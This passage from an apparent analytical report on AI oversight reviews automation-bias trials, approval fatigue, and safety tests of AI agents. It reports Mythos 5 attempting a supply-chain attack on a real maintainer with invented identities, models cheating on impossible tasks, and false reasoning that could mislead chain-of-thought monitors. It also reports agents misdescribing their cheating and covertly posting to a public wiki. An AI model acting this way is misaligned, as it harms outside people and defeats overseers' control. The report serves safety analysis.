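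In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

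The AI helped a great deal on average, but the results were worse in the situation that matters for control, where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these 48 cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

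The citations may have misled the doctors. But the doctors judged the sources themselves after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its source more generously. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to randomly attach convincing and unconvincing sources to the same wrong answers.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of pathologists that produced 5,264 observations with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 0.2% figure is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, so the 10% figure is a better guide to how well a person works as a safeguard.

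*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable balance. Medical experts used AI support to judge whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to follow the AI 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Under time pressure, these harmful switches stayed at about 7% of all assessments, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The researchers had too little usable data for a firm test, so the comparison is rough. Still, it goes against the common assumption that people defer to machines mainly because they are in a hurry.

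### Approval prompts for AI agents

Doctors in these trials consider six or 16 questions, while a programmer supervising a coding agent may see a hundred prompts in a morning to approve or reject a command. Nearly all of the commands are harmless. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention to such prompts as they accumulate. These conditions resemble those in which Parasuraman's participants did worst, because the programmer has other work and the agent's behaviour gives her little reason to monitor it closely.

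Developers can count how often users approve prompts and how many switch to automatic approval, but these counts are observations, not experiments. Suppose users should refuse 20 of 1,000 prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and a user who clicks without reading would approve 100%. Developers therefore can't infer from an approval rate in the high nineties much of anything about whether users are paying attention. The time users take to respond is a little more informative, because nobody can read a 40-line script in one second.

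Automatic approval is just as ambiguous. A user may turn it on because she is tired of prompts, or because she has moved the agent to an isolated machine with no live data, where approving each command would waste time. If experienced users choose it more often than beginners, they may have grown complacent or learned which jobs are safe. A developer could find out which by showing different kinds of prompt to randomly chosen users, or by planting harmless test commands that any attentive person would refuse.

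An obvious response is to show fewer prompts and save them for commands that matter. Whether this helps depends on how good the filter is, as an invented example shows. A user with 200 prompts a day catches 30% of the dangerous commands. With only 20 prompts a day, she would catch 80% of those that reach her. If the filter passes 90% of dangerous commands to her and approves the rest automatically, the share she catches is:

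*0.9 × 0.8 = 72%*

That is more than twice as good as before. The filter would break even if it passed on only 37.5% of the dangerous commands (0.3 ÷ 0.8). But this calculation assumes that her attention recovers when the prompts become rarer. If she still catches only 30% of the dangerous commands she sees, the filter makes things slightly worse. The filter may also be worst at recognising unusual commands, such as one that looks like routine maintenance but runs on the live database, and then she never sees them.

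### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Training.** The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure it, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Pakistani trial fits these findings. Every participant had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, but this was not enough to prevent automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the bias somewhat.

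The evidence so far on whether explanations help people spot an AI system's errors is discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The sources cited in the dermatology study are similarly discouraging. An explanation may give a careful reader something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

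Designers can force a check by making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This should help because it gives people something to compare with the advice. Chanda and colleagues did this and also made doctors rate every citation, yet the doctors still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed with them. All the doctors followed the same procedure, so the study cannot show how many they would have given up without it. The method is also awkward for AI agents, because a programmer who has to write each command before seeing the agent's version has little reason to use the agent.

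**Accuracy cues.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

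The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three other language models from different families. This is a sensible way to direct a doctor's attention, but the trial may overestimate how well it works. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. Real errors may come from gaps in training data that several models have in common. In that kind of common-cause failure, the light would be green for the mistakes that the doctor most needs to catch. The trial also gave both cues together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure had any effect.

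**Deliberate failures.** Some of the older results suggest that people supervise a system better if it occasionally fails. Drivers took over a full second faster the next time they had to, and people whose automation varied in reliability kept checking it. If a company plants harmless failures to measure its monitoring, they might therefore also keep its supervisors alert. The evidence is indirect, however. In these studies, a driver's second takeover usually came soon after the first, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last until a failure six months later.

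### Failures that come once in years

In nearly all these experiments, failures are much more frequent than the ones people worry about. In the two trials with deliberate errors, half the recommendations that some doctors saw were wrong. The lung pathologists saw a wrong prediction about once in 44 observations. By contrast, an engineer who approves 50 commands a day might see one dangerous command a year, or one in about 12,500.

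Researchers choose frequent failures partly for statistical reasons. A person can be surprised by a first failure only once, so a realistic experiment gets one result from each participant. If 16 of 20 people noticed the failure in one group and 10 of 20 in another, the difference (80% against 50%) would be very important in practice but would fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.10). Giving each person many failures solves this problem, but it also teaches everyone to expect them.

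The experiments probably understate complacency, partly because participants know that someone is studying them. The experiments are also short. People who check less after 20 minutes with a steady machine are unlikely to check more after a year, and the Uber driver in Tempe had completed her route 73 times.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. In 14 of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation, the participants were students, whose mistakes could not harm their careers or a real patient or passenger. Only five of the 129 driving studies used a real car on a road or track. At work, a supervisor may have colleagues, independent alarms and years of experience with the system. The expert participants in the 18 experiments showed the same trade-off as the students, but there were too few experts for this result to be conclusive.

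Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex workplace. They would rather develop design principles from studies of complex settings. They seem right about exact numbers. Dermatologists defended 65% of right answers, for example, but that figure can't be used as the detection rate for engineers who approve database commands. The objection is less persuasive against the general direction of the findings, because it recurs in cockpits, cars and clinics, and the Tempe crash illustrates it outside the laboratory.

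A company can get a better estimate of the detection rate by testing its own staff. If it plants one harmless but clearly wrong command a week among an engineer's prompts, she will meet about 50 a year instead of one. If she refuses 45 of them, her true detection rate for commands of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted commands have to resemble real failures, and she has to treat every one as real. The second condition is hard to meet. The pilots at Volk Field believed a false alarm because they knew it could not be a drill, but an engineer who has seen 50 drills and no real failure may mistake a real failure for another drill.

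## Tests of how AI agents behave when the set-up is wrong

If an engineer misses a dangerous command, or an agent has the wrong instructions or too much access, the result depends on whether the agent stops, asks somebody, or carries on. If it stops, the operator loses some time, but if it carries on, the damage can grow, as it did when Yue's agent kept deleting her email. Case reports can't show which response is typical, because cases where the agent stops don't make the news. Researchers can find out by putting many agents in the same faulty set-up.

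### AISI's tests of July 2026

One of the best-documented examples comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for capture-the-flag exercises like Anthropic's. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools and, as is usual in such tests, had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

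| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

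Mistakes by AISI's staff helped this happen. The prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits but, as OpenAI notes, it did not explain how agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough. Faulty prompts don't fully explain what happened, though, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds.

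Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. Those choices explain why an attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 3%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. But one agent left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs count as fewer than nine independent observations. The other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of overstepping as high as 28%.

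Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Replaying the same situation

Anthropic's earlier disclosure compared three models, but each faced a different scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, made a much better comparison by replaying the worst July run under controlled conditions. The researchers took the record of that run up to the moment before the model submitted its malicious code and compacted it into a summary, the same step that Yue blamed for losing her instruction to wait. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a separate program imitated the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the real internet.

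The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was live. With about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked, and it did so in every sample even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

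A plain prohibition worked far better than 16 facts from which the model could have inferred the same rule. An operator who explains the situation to an agent and expects it to infer the limits therefore takes a bigger risk than one who states them. The remaining 12% is still too high for an action that nobody can undo, though it is a rough figure (95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%) and might have been lower if the ban had been in the user's own instructions, where operators normally put such rules.

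The gap between answers and actions also makes it less reliable for a company to check an agent by quizzing it about its limits before putting it to work. Mythos 5 would have passed such a quiz, as would five of the other six models in this experiment, yet those five often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would do real harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

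The replays also show how models justified carrying on. Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but any programmer who uses such assistants might have that file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, because the action looks acceptable if the monitor believes the false premise. A monitor would also often find no explicit reasoning about harm, which appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

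Anthropic ran its own replays, each starting deep inside a run that had already gone wrong. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. That makes it hard to blame the set-up alone. When Mythos 5 started fresh in July, it overstepped in nine of 43 runs, and few of those went as far as the worst one. The 83% is therefore the chance that Mythos 5 carries on from a bad position, and an operator also needs to know how often an agent gets into one.

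### Asking when nobody is there to answer

In September 2026, AISI published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests were entirely simulated, again with the hacking filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

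These rates count only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. A model that tries and fails counts the same as one that never tries. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may therefore reflect better hacking skills.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

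The model is partly to blame for that, but so is the automated reply. A company that runs agents overnight might easily write a similar reply to keep jobs from stalling, and its oversight channel would then approve requests nobody had read. This would be easy to fix. If the reply refused anything outside the listed targets, or paused the run until morning, asking for permission would become a real safeguard. AISI's results suggest that this would at least catch the many runs in which Astra asked first.

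### Unclear instructions and impossible tasks

All these tests ask a model to hack something, which few companies do. An earlier AISI study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, used a wider range of situations. It describes 11 artificial environments in which a model could do something its operators would not want, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it. The researchers switched 12 features of the environment on and off at random, in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. Because everything else stayed the same, they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

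Two of the largest effects came from instructions that an operator might well forget to write. One told the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and the other covered whether it should consult people or act independently. Two others came from whether the prompt gave the model an explicit goal and whether the people in the scenario seemed to want something different. Each of these last two multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%.

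These effects are modest compared with the jump from 12% to 100% in the Mythos 5 replays. An average over 11 environments and 23 models can hide a few situations where one missing sentence determines the outcome. The study also can't show why a conflict of goals matters. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may just draw its attention to the messages.

Another common fault is a task that nobody can complete. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a shortcut and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats this as an extreme case of a widespread behaviour. Every model that AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that it took an action outside the task's scope or against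 its rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The impossible task had no matched solvable version, so the test can't show how much the fault contributed to the model's behaviour.

Operators also could not rely on asking the agent afterwards. When AISI questioned the models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time.

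### Whether newer models do better

Neither the study of instructions nor the cheating analysis found a clear trend with capability, though AISI saw some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals. Comparisons between successive models have had mixed results. Drawing on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is hard or impossible, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes Anthropic's simulations of severely harmful behaviour.

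| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI's hard or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Anthropic's simulations | An earlier Mythos model: about 80% | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| AISI's replays of the July run | Opus 5: often attacked | Opus 5.5: never attacked |

The first two rows rank the same two models in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's blog post, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. The two results could both be right, because OpenAI counted any step beyond the authorised target, while AISI counted completed attacks of one kind, and Astra, the more skilful model, may complete more of the attacks it attempts. OpenAI may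 also have trained Astra on lessons from the breach that inspired OpenAI's test, in which case the 0% would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations. A company choosing between the two models should give more weight to the AISI result than to OpenAI's, since a single type of failure is enough to show that the problem remains.

The improvement in the last row is also uncertain, because Opus 5.5 more often wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Suspicion can also encourage an attack, as when Mythos 5 used its belief that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead. A test can therefore understate or overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, depending on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations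 too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are in real use.

### From test results to everyday risk

None of these percentages is a failure rate for a product. For an agent in ordinary use, the chance that a set-up error leads to harm on a given task is roughly:

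*chance of a set-up error × chance that the agent oversteps × chance that containment fails*

The tests measure only how often an agent oversteps when the set-up is wrong. In July the internet was open in every run, so containment could not have stopped anything. Suppose a company sets up one task in 200 wrongly, its agent oversteps in 30% of those, and its barriers fail one time in ten. Harm would follow about once in 6,700 tasks. A company with the same agent and no barriers would have ten times as many accidents. The agent would probably overstep less often in a finished product with its filters on, and the same applies to the rate from Anthropic's test breaches.

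Evidence from more ordinary work is thinner. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did the flagging itself and acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what it can conclude from the results.

Companies have more control over the other two terms, as AISI's next accident illustrates. After July, AISI promised extra checks that its tasks were set up correctly. In December 2026 it announced results from a test on a harder simulated network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Two models broke into the network in all 23 of their completed runs. They had been told to break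 in, so the result can't show whether they would have respected a limit. But AISI had run the whole test without internet access, so this time its mistake could affect only a fictional company.

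## The case for stronger oversight and the objections to it

In AISI's December test, the barrier held even though staff made a mistake. As far as accidents are concerned, the case for stronger oversight is that AI systems need more safeguards like that one.

### The argument in premises

The guidance and research on AI accidents support an argument along these lines:

1. People and machines will sometimes fail, and no amount of care will reduce the rate to zero.
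2. Wide use gives even rare failures many chances to happen.
3. AI agents can do harm faster than people can notice it and intervene.
4. Some of that harm is irreversible.
5. People should not accept a risk of serious, irreversible harm that they could reduce at reasonable cost.
6. Safeguards against such harm should therefore not depend on anyone or anything working without error.

The first four premises are empirical, so evidence could refute them. The fifth is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

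The evidence that failures will continue is mostly historical. Stix and colleagues argue in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that developers could guarantee a system won't fail only by ruling out every unknown way it could fail before it enters service, which no one has yet done for a complex technology. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise bases its incident framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Failures in general are inevitable, but containment can make some particular failures impossible.

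The premise about wide use follows if every use carries some chance of failure. The claims about speed and irreversibility are true of only some tasks. An agent that pays suppliers can send a hundred payments in a morning, and the company may never recover the money. If an agent drafts the minutes of a meeting, its user can correct almost any mistake the next day. The argument is therefore strong for the first agent and weak for the second, and applying it equally to both overstates it.

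Most of the disagreement is likely to be about how much organisations should give up for stronger oversight. The strictest official position comes from the Five Eyes security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), their joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, it puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This balance is a judgement that no experiment could prove right. The agencies' job is to prevent security failures, and a software company with good backups could reasonably choose differently.

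The conclusion also doesn't imply that more people should monitor screens. A safeguard that relies on a supervisor to catch every bad command works only if the supervisor makes no mistakes.

### Measures that follow from the argument

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence, and CISA, which helps defend civilian networks and infrastructure. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not imply a machine cleverer than people.

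Both documents start with enforced permissions. The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. It also recommends checking permissions at every request, because a check made only at start-up leaves an old permission in force after somebody has changed their mind. Login details should also expire when the job ends, which would fix the problem at the mail-order company, where an agent kept working on a login issued earlier. The October practices, as summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, tell operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

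The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval before an agent takes actions that are hard to undo, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy would also treat deleting it as routine, and so would not ask for approval.

The guidance also recommends rollback, mainly in the sense of returning an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This is useful, but it doesn't restore anything the agent has deleted. To recover deleted data, a company needs a separate copy in a place the agent cannot write to.

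Isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it may be using several connected services at once, participants said at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists cancelling the agent's login details among the methods that need more work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October document recommends shutdown policies that cover monitor outages as well as bad behaviour by agents. An agent would then stop when its monitor went down. Operators should also confirm that the shutdown mechanism works before they restart anything. The National Law Review adds that they should check the repair, for example by replaying the incident against the new controls.

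Monitoring is independent only if the agent cannot influence it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using several separate monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with the system logs, and preventing agents from writing to those logs. The October practices suggest canaries, which are traps placed where no agent should go. A canary could be a file of fake passwords on a machine outside the test network, which an agent could open only if it had escaped. Methods for monitoring products in everyday use are less settled. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on the subject, and it reports repeated calls for more guidance.

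Near-miss reporting lets organisations learn from each other's mistakes. The October document invites organisations to share near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes a short standard record: the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, how staff detected and contained it, who was affected, and the conditions for restarting. The record would also separate what people observed from their theories about what the agent intended. That separation would have helped in the Replit case, where published accounts presented the agent's talk of panic almost as a finding.

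Emergency plans address failures that all other safeguards miss. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation rules, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025, simulating an urgent loss of control at an AI developer, that had already suggested a need for such measures. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. About a year later, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after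 an alert that should have stopped it.

RAND was writing about potentially catastrophic failures of general-purpose AI, and most companies don't need a plan for those. But a small firm can apply the same idea in a one-page document that lists who is authorized to switch the agent off, the command that does it, and when someone last tested it.

### What the law requires so far

Nearly all of these measures are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring them, though in separate provisions for different systems.

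Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or that help to run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters because a badly timed stop can leave a database half changed. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the agents involved in the best-known accidents of this kind, because writing software and tidying an inbox are not on the high-risk list.

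Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines given by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 15 days or two days for the most severe incidents, come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions only if they lead to a listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a near miss would not normally qualify.

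California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that wiped every record at a hospital would fall outside the loss-of-control clause unless a patient was physically harmed.

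For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits there. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying that current US transparency laws would not cover such events. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about it, but did not say when. According to The Vanguard USA, a US Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but the bill would not cover most other users.

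Laws triggered by physical injury make sense for cars and medicines, but they apply late for AI agents, because an organisation would learn most from the failures that stopped short of injury.

### Whether a "control incident" includes operator error

The October document says an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set on the agent's task or set to keep the agent under human oversight. This definition may influence how other rules describe accidents. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies say an agent can cause a control incident by exploiting a weakness created by human error.

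That covers some operator errors but not others. The rows below apply the wording to cases and invented examples from earlier in the report, although the agencies wrote it mainly for advanced agents in training and testing.

| Event | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| Somebody leaves a test machine online by mistake, and an agent uses the connection to break into a stranger's system. | Yes. Human error created the weakness and the agent exploited it. |
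| A manager tells an agent to delete all "test" accounts, and it deletes Test Valley Farms. | Probably not. The operator directed the deletion. |
| An office manager grants full access to a mailbox by accident, and the agent deletes 2,000 messages while tidying up. | Unclear. It depends on whether her unspoken wish to keep the messages counts as an implicit limit. |
| A tired supervisor approves a dangerous command without reading it. | Probably not, if the approval counts as direction. |
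| A software change disables the stop command, and nobody needs it for seven months. | No, because no agent did anything. It might be a near miss. |

So the definition includes an operator's error when an agent then does something nobody asked for. It leaves out cases where the agent followed a wrong instruction and cases where oversight broke down while the agent behaved well. The think tank's definition of loss of control has the same weakness, because it also required the AI system to depart from its constraints.

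The omission is defensible in a document about agents that exceed their instructions. But if a company used the definition as its only test for what to record, its log would omit the latent faults that make the next incident worse. The near-miss category helps somewhat because it includes events that presented a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident. A broken stop command surely presents such a risk, but staff would have to think of reporting it.

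NIST may fill the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes a different objection, that the NIST document was not written for the outside organisations that agents affect. Its writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI developers between July and October 2026. About half involved incidents that reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He sells security services to such organisations, but his point is sound, because advice on how to run OpenAI's tests could not have helped Hugging Face.

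### Human overseers are unreliable

Many proposals for stronger oversight would require a person to approve what the machine does. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks this is often worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies require. Green also found that because the policies lead people to expect a human check, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and harder to hold anyone responsible for the results.

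The first of these findings agrees with the experiments on pilots, drivers and doctors. It is a serious problem for Article 14, which expects overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were aware of automation bias and still relied too much on AI.

Green wants governments to oversee algorithms through institutions instead of individuals. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human check works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

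His criticism weakens the case for human approval, but not for most of the other measures. People can also make mistakes when they set a permission or a spending cap, but they set it once and without time pressure, while a supervisor has to judge each new command correctly as it arrives.

Green's evidence also comes largely from people who judge individual cases with an algorithm's advice, such as judges who see a risk score. An engineer who approves a deletion can sometimes check a plain fact, such as which database the command will run on, and may do that more reliably than a judge can predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody has tested this well. Until somebody does, a company that lists "human approval" as a safeguard should say what share of bad commands its reviewers catch. If it doesn't know, it would be prudent to assume the share is low when deciding what access to give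 the agent.

### Safeguards can cause failures

On 11 December 2024, software that OpenAI had installed to monitor its systems took down ChatGPT, the company's API and its video generator Sora for more than four hours. The outage, which OpenAI described in a published account, is a good modern example of Perrow's worry about safety devices.

OpenAI uses software called Kubernetes to run its services on large groups of computers, called clusters. Kubernetes has a control plane, which manages the cluster, and a data plane, which does the work that customers see. To monitor the control plane better, engineers deployed a new service that collected measurements from it. The service's settings made every computer in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane at the same time. The load grew with the size of the cluster, and the control plane collapsed in OpenAI's largest clusters.

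The data plane should have been able to run alone for a while, but its programs found one another through a directory service that relied on the control plane. Stored copies of the directory kept everything running for about 20 minutes, so the faulty service spread to more clusters before anyone saw the damage. Engineers had tested the change on a smaller cluster, where it caused no trouble.

The engineers identified the cause within minutes and knew they had to remove the new service. To do that they needed the control plane, but the same fault that caused the outage had left it too overloaded to respond. They regained access by shrinking the clusters, blocking some requests and adding capacity. All services had recovered by 7:38 p.m. Pacific time, four hours and 22 minutes after the trouble began.

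This outage involved ordinary infrastructure monitoring software, not a monitor of agents' actions, and no AI model misbehaved. But the same mechanism would apply to agent oversight. If a company makes every agent action wait for a central program to check it, a failure of that program would stop all the company's agents or, if the designers chose to let actions proceed when the checker is down, leave them all unchecked.

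The amount of official advice makes the worry more pressing. The Five Eyes guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices. Some remove things, such as unnecessary permissions. Others add trust scores for agents, a second agent to check the first one's tasks, a requirement that several agents agree before a risky action, and cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request. An organisation that adopted the whole list would make its system more complex and more tightly coupled. The guidance itself warns that agent systems consist of tightly coupled parts, and that subtle incompatibilities can cause failures across the whole system.

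Stop commands also carry risks. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may overreact by suspending the whole system. If one agent schedules ambulances, stopping every agent because one behaves unusually could do more harm than the fault.

The reply to this objection is to prefer safeguards that remove something, such as a permission or a network connection, because removal adds no new part that can break. Where a safeguard has to be an active program, its designers can work out what happens if it fails and make sure the failure doesn't also disable the means of repair. OpenAI drew similar lessons and promised to release infrastructure changes in stages, make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, test its systems by deliberately causing faults, and build an emergency route into the control plane that would work under heavy load.

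These precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because an emergency route is also another way into the system. The objection rules out assuming that every extra safeguard helps.

### "Human error" can protect the designer

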